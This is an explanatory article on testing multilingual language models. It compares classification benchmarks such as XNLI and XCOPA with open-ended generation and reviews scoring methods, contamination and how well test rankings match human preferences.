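# Evaluating open-ended generation in multilingual language models

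## Multilingual models and two ways of testing them

A multilingual language model is a single model that reads and writes many languages. Given a string of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it writes by choosing one token after another. A token is a chunk of text that in English averages about three-quarters of a word. The model uses the same numerical weights for every language, so patterns learned from English text can help it in Malay, and it can work in languages that are scarce in its training data, though usually less well. The models behind ChatGPT and their main rivals are multilingual in this sense.

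Developers train such a model in two stages, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes for readers outside the field. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text, and at the end of this stage it can do little else. Post-training then teaches it to respond well to requests. One common method is instruction tuning, in which developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and adjust the weights until the model produces answers of that kind. For example, given the Malay question *Apakah nasi lemak?* ("What is nasi lemak?"), a model that has only been pre-trained may well continue with another quiz question, because lists of questions are common on the web. After instruction tuning, it explains that nasi lemak is rice cooked in coconut milk.

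The pairs used for instruction tuning have been overwhelmingly in English. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) compared the main collections and found that Alpaca, with 52,000 pairs, was entirely English, the data behind Meta's Llama 2 was 90% English, and even xP3, which was designed to be multilingual, was 39% English. They addressed this imbalance through Aya, a year-long volunteer project under the non-profit lab Cohere For AI, in which 2,997 contributors in 119 countries wrote or corrected 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, about 2% of them in English. *Aya Model* (2024) documents a model the lab also trained, which has 13 billion weights, starts from the earlier multilingual model mT5, and received instruction tuning in 101 languages.

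A high-resource language has plenty of digital text for training and testing models, and a low-resource language has little. A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its category. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's URLs, while some languages of poorer countries have little presence online despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. Singh and colleagues sort languages with a six-step scale from earlier work, counting steps 0 to 2 as low-resource, 3 as mid-resource and 4 to 5 as high-resource. On that scale Basque is high-resource and Javanese is low-resource, although Javanese has many times more speakers. Singh and colleagues also list Portuguese as high-resource in one place and mid-resource in another, so the boundaries are not firm.

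### What people ask for

OpenAI publishes the largest public record of what people ask a chatbot. For each month from July 2024 to September 2026, a language model sorted a million messages from adult users of ChatGPT's consumer plans into 23 categories, and OpenAI released the totals. Using these data, Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness, made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026. Writing made up 21.4%, down from 34.1% in July 2024. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts requests for information at about one in five. These three categories therefore make up roughly seven in ten requests, and nearly all of them call for text that the model composes itself. The fall in writing does not change this, because practical guidance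 is also open-ended.

Chatterji and colleagues give a finer breakdown for an earlier period, May 2024 to June 2025. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all messages and how-to advice 8.5%, together about two-thirds of practical guidance. The remaining third includes health, fitness and self-care as well as creative ideation, so brainstorming in the strict sense is well under a tenth of use. About two-thirds of writing requests ask the model to edit, translate or summarise text that the user supplies. A test weighted by actual use would give brainstorming much less weight than tutoring or editing.

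OpenAI warns that the sample in its *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out enterprise accounts and its coding agent, and so probably understates business and technical use. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025, which suggests that its true share is somewhat higher than the consumer figures show. A more important gap for multilingual testing is that the files divide requests by country, age and subscription plan, among other things, but not by language. Yet according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages, and the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest since July 2023.

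The limited evidence from other languages points the same way. The French government runs a public arena where people put French prompts to chatbots and record their preferences. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that researchers sorted more than 175,000 of these conversations and found four dominant kinds of request, which were learning, seeking advice, generating content and retrieving information. These are close to the ChatGPT list.

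In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, taking up to 250 users from each of 227 countries. Schooling was the most common main use in two-thirds of the countries, and its share tended to be larger in poorer countries. Their definition of schooling includes structured questions like those on assignments. Some of these are presumably multiple choice, so real users do ask questions in the format of the older tests.

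Their second finding complicates building a test from usage logs. English was strongly overrepresented among users in Asia and Africa, and the languages that models handled badly were especially rare in the conversations. People seem to switch to English when the model serves their own language poorly. If so, the logs, and any test prompts drawn from them, underrepresent what speakers of Yoruba or Burmese would ask for in their own language. The data are from 2024, and the effect may be smaller now that models have improved a great deal.

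### Choosing an answer and writing one

There are two basic ways to test a model in a given language. A *classification test*, also called a *discriminative test*, has the model choose from a fixed set of answers, and its choice is either right or wrong. A test of *open-ended generation* has the model write its own answer to a request that has many acceptable answers.

One way to test a multilingual model is to have it choose between fixed answers. A classification item about nasi lemak, invented here in the style of the test set XCOPA, might begin *Nasi itu terasa lemak. Apakah sebabnya?* ("The rice tastes rich. What is the cause?"). The options are *Ali memasaknya dengan santan* ("Ali cooked it with coconut milk") and *Ali membasuh pinggan* ("Ali washed the plates"). The score is the percentage of items the model gets right, and a model that guesses would get about half right. Once someone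 has written the items, marking them takes no knowledge of Malay. The model need not write Malay either, because the tester can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two options.

The open-ended version, *Apakah nasi lemak?*, is an entry in the Aya Dataset. The contributor's answer describes a traditional Malay dish of rice cooked in coconut milk, sometimes with pandan leaf for scent, that is common in Malaysia, Singapore, Brunei and parts of Indonesia. Another answer could leave out the pandan, mention the chilli paste and fried anchovies that usually come with the rice, and be just as good. A *long-form answer*, of a paragraph or more, involves more of these choices because its quality depends on facts, structure and language together.

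A *brainstorming prompt* is even looser because it asks for several ideas, which the reader judges as a set. One example is *Cadangkan lima cara untuk menjadikan nasi lemak lebih sihat* ("Suggest five ways to make nasi lemak healthier"). All five suggestions may be sensible, but two may repeat the same idea, such as using less coconut milk and using thinner coconut milk. The Malay may be grammatical but include Indonesian words, which a Malaysian reader notices at once. Evaluators have to decide how much each fault matters, and a percentage-correct score doesn't help them do that.

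Translation, summarisation and question answering fall between the two kinds of test. The model writes its own text, but the tester can measure how close it comes to a reference answer. This makes these tasks much easier to score than brainstorming, which largely explains why they spread first.

### How the gap arose

Researchers built multilingual classification tests early on. In XNLI (2018), the model labels the relation between two sentences, and in XCOPA (2020), it picks the likelier cause or effect. The tests of generated text each covered one task: TyDi QA for question answering (2020), XL-Sum for summaries and FLORES for translation (both 2021). In February 2024, Singh and colleagues reviewed the existing tests and found none that covered "brainstorming, planning, and other unstructured, long-form responses" across languages. They released the Aya evaluation suite, a collection of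 open-ended prompts, to begin addressing this gap. The Aya model's developers tested it both ways, reporting scores on XNLI, XCOPA and similar sets alongside the preferences of human raters and of a language model.

Other researchers have since released more benchmarks. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 public benchmarks in which multilingual models generate text, several of them open-ended. One of these, PolyWrite, has about 155 machine-translated prompts in each of 240 languages. But the paper also found that the benchmarks developers most often report when they release a model are FLORES-200 for translation, XL-Sum for summaries and MGSM for school mathematics, all of which have reference answers. Open-ended multilingual tests hardly existed in 2024. By late 2025 they were available, but few laboratories used the same ones, and those that did often scored them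 differently.

### The parts of an open-ended evaluation

An open-ended evaluation consists of a prompt, an answer, criteria, a judge and statistics. A weakness in any of them can change which model ranks first.

Prompts in a test language are native, translated or localised. A proficient speaker writes a *native prompt* directly in the test language, such as the Malay *Apakah nasi lemak?* A *translated prompt* is first written in another language, usually English, and then translated by a person or a machine, so a request for Thanksgiving recipes is still about Thanksgiving in Malay. A *localised prompt* is a translated prompt in which the translator has replaced places, institutions and customs with local ones, so the same request becomes one for Hari Raya recipes, for the festival at the end of Ramadan.

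Each model being compared then answers the prompt. A model that samples its words at random will write a different answer each time, so a single answer per prompt is a noisy sample of its output. Kreutzer and colleagues collected five answers per prompt in one of their comparisons.

The criteria define what makes an answer good. For the healthier nasi lemak, they might include the number of distinct ideas that a home cook could use. For the explanation of the dish, they might include factual accuracy, order and *naturalness*, which is how much the text reads as if a native speaker wrote it. A *rubric* is a written list of such criteria, sometimes with weights. Many evaluations have no rubric and only ask which of two answers is better, leaving the judge to choose the criteria.

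The judge may be a person who reads the language well or an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. LLM judges are attractive because they cost little and because people who can assess a long answer in Yoruba are harder to recruit than people who can assess one in English. But Kreutzer and colleagues point out that judging text in many languages is itself a multilingual task, and an LLM judge may be weak in the languages where human raters are hardest to find.

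Evaluators usually summarize judgments of paired answers with the *win-rate difference*, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers model A minus the share on which it prefers model B. Suppose that on 250 Malay prompts the judge prefers A on 120 and B on 95, and calls 35 a tie. The difference is (120 − 95) / 250 = 0.10 in favour of A. With so few prompts, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.21, so the two models could easily be equally good at writing Malay.

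## What XNLI and XCOPA measure

XNLI and XCOPA are reading tests that researchers still use to compare multilingual models.

### The items

XNLI tests natural language inference. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* otherwise. In one English item the premise is "You don't have to stay there" and the hypothesis is "You can leave", so the label is entailment. A German item pairs a premise about an area close to starvation during the Depression with the hypothesis that the Depression lasted more than ten years. The hypothesis may well be true, but the label is neutral because the premise neither implies it nor rules it out.

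To build *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) took 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including government documents, telephone conversations and the novel *Captain Blood*. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label, which gave 7,500 pairs. Four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority vote became the official label. Professional translators then translated the premises and hypotheses separately into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu, bringing the total to 112,500 pairs. The team copied the labels over from the English.

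Guessing gets about one XNLI item in three right, but a model can beat that without understanding much. A word for "no", "not" or "never" is one of the two strongest clues to contradiction in each of the 15 languages. On the English set that XNLI extends, a classifier that saw only one of the two sentences reached 53%.

XCOPA tests commonsense reasoning about cause and effect. Each item has a premise, a question about either its cause or its result, and two alternatives. For the premise "The girl found a bug in her cereal", the question is what happened as a result, and the alternatives are "She poured milk in the bowl" and "She lost her appetite". Choosing correctly requires background knowledge that isn't in the text, namely that insects put people off their food. For "My eyes became red and puffy", the question is about the cause, and the alternatives are sobbing and laughing.

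*XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) is a translation of COPA, an English test from 2011, into 11 languages from 11 families, including Haitian Creole and a variety of Quechua. Each language has 100 items for development and 500 for testing. One translator per language labelled every English item before translating it, and could replace unfamiliar things with familiar ones, so the Tamil version has a pipe where the English has a faucet. On the test items, 97.6% of the translators' labels matched the majority label. Guessing gives 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 points on 500 items. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 65.8% in Italian but 51.6% in Quechua, which is within one standard error of guessing.

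### Two ways to score a generative model

In 2018, researchers trained a classifier on labelled English pairs and then ran it on the other languages. The classifier output a label directly, but a generative model produces text, which the tester has to turn into a choice.

*Probability scoring* does this without letting the model write anything. The tester puts the item into a template and has the model compute how probable each option is as a continuation. If x is the prompt and an option consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the option's score is

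score = (1/n) × [log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Suppose the cereal premise is followed by "so", and the model gives "she lost her appetite" an average log-probability of −1.9 per token and "she poured milk in the bowl" −2.3. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 15% and 10%, so the model has picked the lost appetite and earns the point.

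XNLI's labels are categories, so the tester has to choose a word for each. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), which introduced Meta's XGLM models, used "Yes" for entailment, "No" for contradiction and "Also" for neutral. The first item above becomes "You don't have to stay there, right? Yes, You can leave", and the scorer compares that string with the versions containing "No" and "Also".

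Some testers compare total log-probabilities without dividing by n. These totals favour short options, because each extra token has a probability below one and so lowers the total. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports both totals and per-token averages because Ukrainian vocative forms average 0.46 tokens longer than nominatives.

Neither version fixes a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) identified in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. Even if a model interprets the cereal item correctly, it may spread its probability over "she felt sick", "she pushed the bowl away" and many other continuations, leaving little for the wording the item provides. They adjust each option's score for how probable that option is in this kind of task, regardless of the specific item.

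A variant avoids the competition by listing the options as A, B and C and comparing only the probabilities of the letters. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) scores multiple-choice items this way, with a single pass through the model per item. But the order of the options can then affect the answer. If a model strongly prefers A, its score depends on how often A is right. The Ukrainian study therefore compares its two scoring methods only for models that answer consistently enough when the order changes.

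In *label matching*, the prompt states the task and the allowed labels, the model generates an answer, and a program searches the answer for a label. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) prefers this approach because probability scoring "does not evaluate the model's realized generation". The paper uses a second language model to extract the choice from a free-form answer and instructs that model not to solve the question itself.

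### How the set-up moves the score

The same model can do well or badly on the same items depending on decisions that have nothing to do with its knowledge of the language. The XGLM paper shows how much the wording of the template matters. Its developers tested a model with 7.5 billion weights on items in several languages, first with an English template and then with one that a native speaker had written in the language of the items. These are the percentages correct, with no worked examples in the prompt:

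| Items | English template | Template in the items' language |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Chinese | 48.5 | 33.5 |
| XNLI, Spanish | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 44.0 | 36.2 |
| XCOPA, Chinese | 63.0 | 69.0 |

On Chinese XNLI, XGLM scored at chance with the Chinese template and 15 points above chance with the English one. On Spanish XNLI, the Spanish template gave the higher score. Each XNLI row has 400 items, so differences of this size are not noise, but the six-point difference on XCOPA could be, because that row has only 100. XGLM is old and weak by current standards, and stronger models are probably less sensitive to the choice of template. Still, a reader who took the table's first row as a measure of XGLM's Chinese would draw opposite conclusions from its two columns.

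Reading the probabilities at the wrong position can distort scores even more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model on the same questions from MMLU, an English knowledge test with four options per question, and changed only the scoring. Conventional probability scoring gave 75.8%. Putting each question in the model's chat format and reading the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply gave 21.1%, slightly below chance, because that was the wrong position for the letter.

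Label matching fails when the program can't find a label in the model's answer. *P-MMEval* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite from Alibaba, includes 120 XNLI items in each of ten languages. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 22.3% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 30.7%, both below the 33% that guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Llama model's low score to poor instruction-following, which made answer extraction fail more often.

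Papers follow different conventions for scoring unreadable answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* counts them as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) instead passes them to another model or drops them from the total. If a model gives 900 readable answers to 1,000 items and 630 of them are right, it scores 63% when the unreadable answers count as wrong and 70% when they are dropped.

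These choices make published scores hard to compare across papers. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, scores about 45% on XNLI in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation* and 65.5% in *P-MMEval*. The two evaluations use different languages, items and set-ups, so the 20-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Comparing models within a single evaluation is much safer than comparing scores from different evaluations.

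### What a correct answer leaves out

Under probability scoring, the model writes nothing and only ranks two alternatives written by people. It could give both Indonesian sentences a tiny probability, rank them correctly, and still continue in English if allowed to write. Under label matching, the model does write, but the required output may be a single word, and that word may be in English even when the item is in Thai.

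The score therefore does not measure most of what a person notices in a written answer. The model produces no ideas that could be judged for variety or good sense. It does not have to choose what to put first, how formally to address the reader, or when to stop. It also does not have to control its grammar and vocabulary for 300 words, which is much harder than for a single word.

To make this concrete, suppose that two models, A and B, take the cereal item in Indonesian, and both choose the lost appetite. Each gets one point. A user then sends both of them an open request on the same unpleasant subject: *Beras saya berkutu. Beri saya lima cara untuk mengatasinya.* ("My rice has weevils. Give me five ways to deal with it.")

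Model A suggests sieving the rice, freezing it for a few days to kill the eggs, storing it in an airtight jar with dried chillies, and buying smaller bags from now on. It starts with what the user can do tonight, gives a reason for each step, and keeps the same level of formality throughout.

Model B's first suggestion is *Simpan beras dalam wadah tertutup* ("Store the rice in a closed container"). Its third, *Pastikan wadah beras selalu tertutup* ("Make sure the rice container is always closed"), repeats the idea. The model addresses the user with the formal *Anda* in one line and the familiar *kamu* in the next, recommends a pest-control firm, and finishes the fifth suggestion in English.

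Any Indonesian reader would prefer A's answer, but B correctly links finding an insect with a spoiled meal, which is all the item required. The two models could match each other on all 500 test items and still differ this much in their writing. This invented example shows only that models with equal scores can write very differently. How often real models do so would have to be measured.

Harder items would not make these tests measure open-ended generation. A classification test at the level of a law exam would measure deeper comprehension and more knowledge, but the model would still only be choosing from a list.

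### What the tests are good for

The tests are still useful. They are cheap because a computer can score thousands of items without human raters, and objective in the sense that the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Once a laboratory publishes its template and scoring rule, another can run the same items and should get nearly the same score, which is rarely true of essay ratings.

Scores are also comparable across languages within one test. A model's Thai and Turkish scores on XCOPA come from the same 500 situations, so neither language got easier questions. Open prompts collected separately from Thai and Turkish users would not ensure this. Averages over several tests are not comparable in the same way. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, reanalysed the published scores of 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets.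 Haitian Creole appeared only in XCOPA, on which models do well, and a plain average ranked it among the ten best-served languages. It dropped to 34th after they adjusted for the difficulty of each test.

The best argument for these tests is that comprehension matters and is still uneven. A model that misreads a request can't answer it well, however fluently it writes. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 with human participants on a comprehension test and found that people did significantly better than the models, except against GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. Current models are well ahead of these three, so the gap has probably narrowed, but this result is reason enough to keep testing comprehension.

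Classification tests also suit narrow engineering questions that don't require a model to write long text. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, uses XNLI and XCOPA to measure performance in Southeast Asian languages. Such tests can help show whether a new tokenizer has made a model worse at understanding Vietnamese.

A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model is at chance on XCOPA in Quechua, under a scoring method that works for it in Italian, it is very unlikely to write a useful explanation in Quechua. A model that scores 95% has met a minimum requirement, but the tester still knows nothing about its prose. In many languages, though, testers have little other evidence. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual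 benchmarks covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three. For the least-resourced group, translation and classification made up more than half of the entries, and instruction following 1%.

### Saturation and contamination

XCOPA's English items have been saturated for some time, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the items to separate them. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 99.6% on them in the results that Hu and colleagues reanalysed, which leaves almost no room to measure how much stronger today's models are. XCOPA's better-resourced languages are probably saturated by now too.

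Models still fall well short of 100% on XNLI, probably in part because of the test itself. In *P-MMEval*, GPT-4o scored 69.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 76.1%. When Conneau and colleagues had two new annotators relabel 100 pairs in each of two languages, they agreed with the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024) repeated the exercise and found 90.5% agreement in English, 66.5% in Hindi and only 60% in Urdu, which points to faults in the translations. If native speakers disagree with four in ten Urdu labels, a model that reads Urdu perfectly will lose many points. A model could still score higher than the annotators by learning the habits of the people who wrote the items, but the higher score would no longer mean better reading.

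Weak models' scores cluster near the bottom. *AlignX* (2025) reports average XNLI scores of 35% to 41% for models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, barely above chance. Its training method raised Gemma 2B from 37.4% to 38.8%, but a gain so close to chance is hard to interpret as better comprehension.

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on three newer benchmarks. They concluded that two of them, one on mathematics and one on general knowledge, are also nearly solved as tests of how well a model's English ability carries over to other languages.

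Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can let a model answer from memory instead of by reading. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, tested for it with a method that needs no access to the training data. The order of items in a test file is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no more probability than a shuffled one. They compared the published order with 768 random shuffles and flagged a model if it favored the published order by a margin that would occur by chance about once in 770 trials. All seven models they tested were flagged on XNLI, and six of the seven on XCOPA. Six of the seven are versions of three models before and after post-training, so the results are not fully independent.

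The order test can detect that a model has seen a file, but it can't measure how much the model gained from it. Uppadhyay and colleagues instead compared each model's performance on the original items with its performance on nine paraphrases of each. They found strong signs of contamination in three older benchmarks, flagging 67.9% of model and language combinations for PAWS-X, which tests paraphrase identification, 45.5% for the mathematics benchmark MGSM, and 21.0% for AfriMGSM, a version of MGSM in African languages. They flagged very few for recent benchmarks. On the translation benchmark FLORES, the order test flagged every model, while the paraphrase test flagged only 1.2% of combinations. Uppadhyay and colleagues did not run the paraphrase test on XNLI or XCOPA, so there is good evidence that models have trained on these items but much less about how far this has raised their scores.

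Translated tests carry an additional risk because a model may have seen the same item in another language. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tested this by translating the test sets of three English benchmarks and further training two open models on the translations. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite the work as evidence that the inflated scores carry over between languages. The risk is especially high for XCOPA, because the English originals of all its items were public for nine years before the translations appeared.

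## Whether classification scores predict the quality of open-ended answers

The two models that tied on a test item and then gave very different advice about weevils in rice were fictional, but several teams have looked for the same pattern in real models. They gave the models both fixed-answer tests and open prompts, then compared the rankings. The rankings mostly agree when the models range from weak to strong, but they agree much less when the models are close in ability, which is when a developer most needs a test.

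### Equal test scores, unequal answers

In *Aya Model*, two models had similar classification scores, but evaluators clearly preferred one model's open-ended answers. The paper compares Aya with mT0, an earlier model of the same size, also based on mT5, that was instruction-tuned in 46 languages. Across four classification tests, XCOPA, XNLI, XStoryCloze (choosing the ending of a short story) and XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to), mT0 averaged 72.9% and Aya 73.9%. When professional annotators compared the models' answers to open prompts, they preferred Aya's about 77% of the time. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred Aya's answers 87% of the time.

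The team also tuned a version of mT0 for 101 languages, called mT0x. It averaged 65.8% on the classification tests, seven points below mT0, yet annotators preferred Aya to each model 77% of the time. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the mT0 comparisons cover fewer languages, but mT0's seven-point lead evidently made little difference to annotators' preferences.

Answer length is much of the explanation. mT0's answers averaged 49 characters, barely enough to suggest one way to make nasi lemak healthier, while Aya's averaged 310. The team attributes mT0's short answers to its training data, much of which consists of classification items rewritten as instructions. Such data teaches a model to give the short answers that score well on classification tests.

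Tests that compare generated text with reference answers predicted the annotators' preferences only a little better than classification scores did. Aya clearly beat mT0x at translating into English, scoring 29.1 against 20.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Its lead was 22.0 to 21.4 on summarisation and 77.8 to 76.1 on question answering. These two leads are too small to suggest the wide margin by which annotators preferred Aya.

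The team also compared two versions of Aya that differed only in the mix of training data. One received more rewritten classification items and similar templated data, and the other more translated data, much of it open-ended. The template-heavy version scored higher on classification (75.1% to 73.9%), summarisation (23.2 to 22.0) and question answering (78.8 to 77.8). On open prompts in five languages, however, GPT-4 preferred the translation-heavy version 47% of the time and the template-heavy version 31% of the time. With 250 prompts per language, that difference is well beyond sampling noise. The team released the translation-heavy version, although the classification average favoured the other.

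This result may not generalise far, for two reasons. First, Aya did beat mT0 on one classification test, a machine-translated version of the knowledge test MMLU, where Aya averaged 37.3% and mT0 31.5% (guessing gives 25%). Second, mT0 is an extreme case. Developers now routinely train chat models on conversations, so two current models with equal scores are unlikely to differ sixfold in the length of their answers.

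### Rankings across a wide field

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain multilingual benchmarks. Of these papers, 66.5% dealt with classification-type tasks, 23.5% with generation, and 10% with both. The review left out machine translation datasets, so it somewhat understates the share of generation.

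They then ran 30 models on eight of the most widely used benchmarks and compared the rankings with those on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Writing is the most common kind of request in the Arena and similar logs, so the ratings are a reasonable but rough measure of how much people like a model's open-ended answers. Wu and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, though two of the tests lack a figure for one language.

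| Test | What the model does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | writes a short answer about a passage | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| XNLI | labels a pair of sentences | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | picks an answer to a knowledge question | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Global-MMLU, human-translated | picks an answer to a knowledge question | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| TruthfulQA | picks the true answer | 0.55 | 0.77 |
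| HellaSwag | picks the likeliest continuation | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| MGSM | solves a school mathematics problem | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| ARC | picks an answer to a science question | 0.74 | 0.82 |

XNLI is a poor predictor here, as the Aya results would suggest. But answer format doesn't explain the differences in the table, since ARC is multiple choice and is among the best predictors, while XQuAD requires the model to write and is the worst. Wu and colleagues think that reasoning carries over between languages and survives translation, whereas tests that depend on linguistic nuance suffer more from translation errors. XQuAD's scoring may also contribute, because a chat model that answers in a full sentence can fail a strict match with the reference.

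Wu and colleagues also argue that localised tests predict preferences better than translated ones, based on one test in one language. CMMLU, a set of questions from real Chinese exams, correlated with the Arena ranking at 0.68, against 0.47 and 0.49 for the two translated versions of MMLU in Chinese. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.47 runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.71, so the gap could be much smaller than it looks. The translated versions of ARC and MGSM also had higher correlations than CMMLU in Chinese, at 0.82 and 0.86, so a test's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether it was translated.

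Other results on translated tests are mixed. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) concluded that translated benchmarks can be a reliable proxy for human preference. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that a model's scores on locally written questions and on questions translated from English could differ by up to 22 points for some languages. These findings are compatible because a translated test can rank models correctly even if every model's score is inaccurate.

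All these correlations share a weakness, because a large, well-trained model tends to beat a small one at everything, and almost any two tests will therefore correlate if the models compared include both kinds. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Gold vs. Translation*. They ran 29 models, from under 2 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, on translated MMLU and on tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. They then tested whether the translated score helps to predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams. On SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, it explained an extra 3.5%, which could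 easily be chance (p = 0.24).

Raw rankings show the same contrast. Translated MMLU ranked about 94% of model pairs in the same order as Skolprov, but only about 75% in the same order as SwedishFacts. SwedishFacts is the only native test in which the model writes its answer, but it also has the most local content, and Thellmann and colleagues say their design can't separate these two explanations for the lower agreement. SwedishFacts also doesn't test prose, because its answers are facts.

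### The WMT25 rankings

The machine translation conference WMT ran a broader comparison of 20 models on several kinds of task (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*). One task used puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the model sees a few phrases of an unfamiliar language with their translations and has to work out how the language handles a new phrase. A program marked the answers by exact match or, for the translation puzzles, by overlap with the official solution. Automatic metrics scored a separate translation task, and human raters scored summarisation and open-ended generation from 1 to 7. The open-ended prompts were localised for each country, and 16 of the 20 models were rated on them.

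This table ranks some of those 16 models against one another on three of the tasks.

| Model | Puzzles | Translation | Open-ended | Open-ended rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.97 |
| Claude 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.96 |
| Mistral Medium | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5.89 |
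| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.87 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 14 | 12 | 12 | 5.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 15 | 15 | 5.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4.27 |

The same four models lead all three rankings, and Mistral 7B is always last. Across all 16 models, the Spearman correlation with the open-ended ranking is 0.92 for the puzzles and 0.97 for translation. Any of these tasks would have been enough to choose correctly between a leading commercial model and a small open one for writing Hindi.

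Kocmi and colleagues publish the ranks as percentiles, which make some models appear to move further than they did. Among the 16 models with both scores, Qwen2.5 7B falls from 13th on the puzzles to 15th on open-ended generation, where the two models just above it lead by 0.03 and 0.04 points. Its percentile falls from 35% to 12%, but the puzzle percentile covers all 20 models, including three that Qwen2.5 beat and that have no open-ended rating. Llama 4 Maverick falls further, from fifth to ninth, but the differences in rating are also small.

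### Models of similar strength

The agreement weakens in the middle of the table. Six models rank fifth to tenth on both the puzzles and open-ended generation: Mistral Medium, Gemma 3 27B, Command A, Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 12B. The Spearman correlation between their two rankings is only 0.14. Their open-ended ratings all lie between 5.87 and 5.96, so the order may be mostly noise. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the 460 ratings per model give a margin of error of about 0.13 on the difference between two models.

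Some weakening is inevitable, even with perfectly reliable ratings. Suppose that a test correlates with preference at r over a wide field of models, that the relation is linear, and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. If one then looks only at models whose test scores spread u times as widely, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.80 and u = 0.25, r′ is about 0.32. The test is as good as before, but the remaining models differ too little for it to tell them apart reliably. A correlation from 30 models of all sizes is therefore of little use for choosing between two strong ones.

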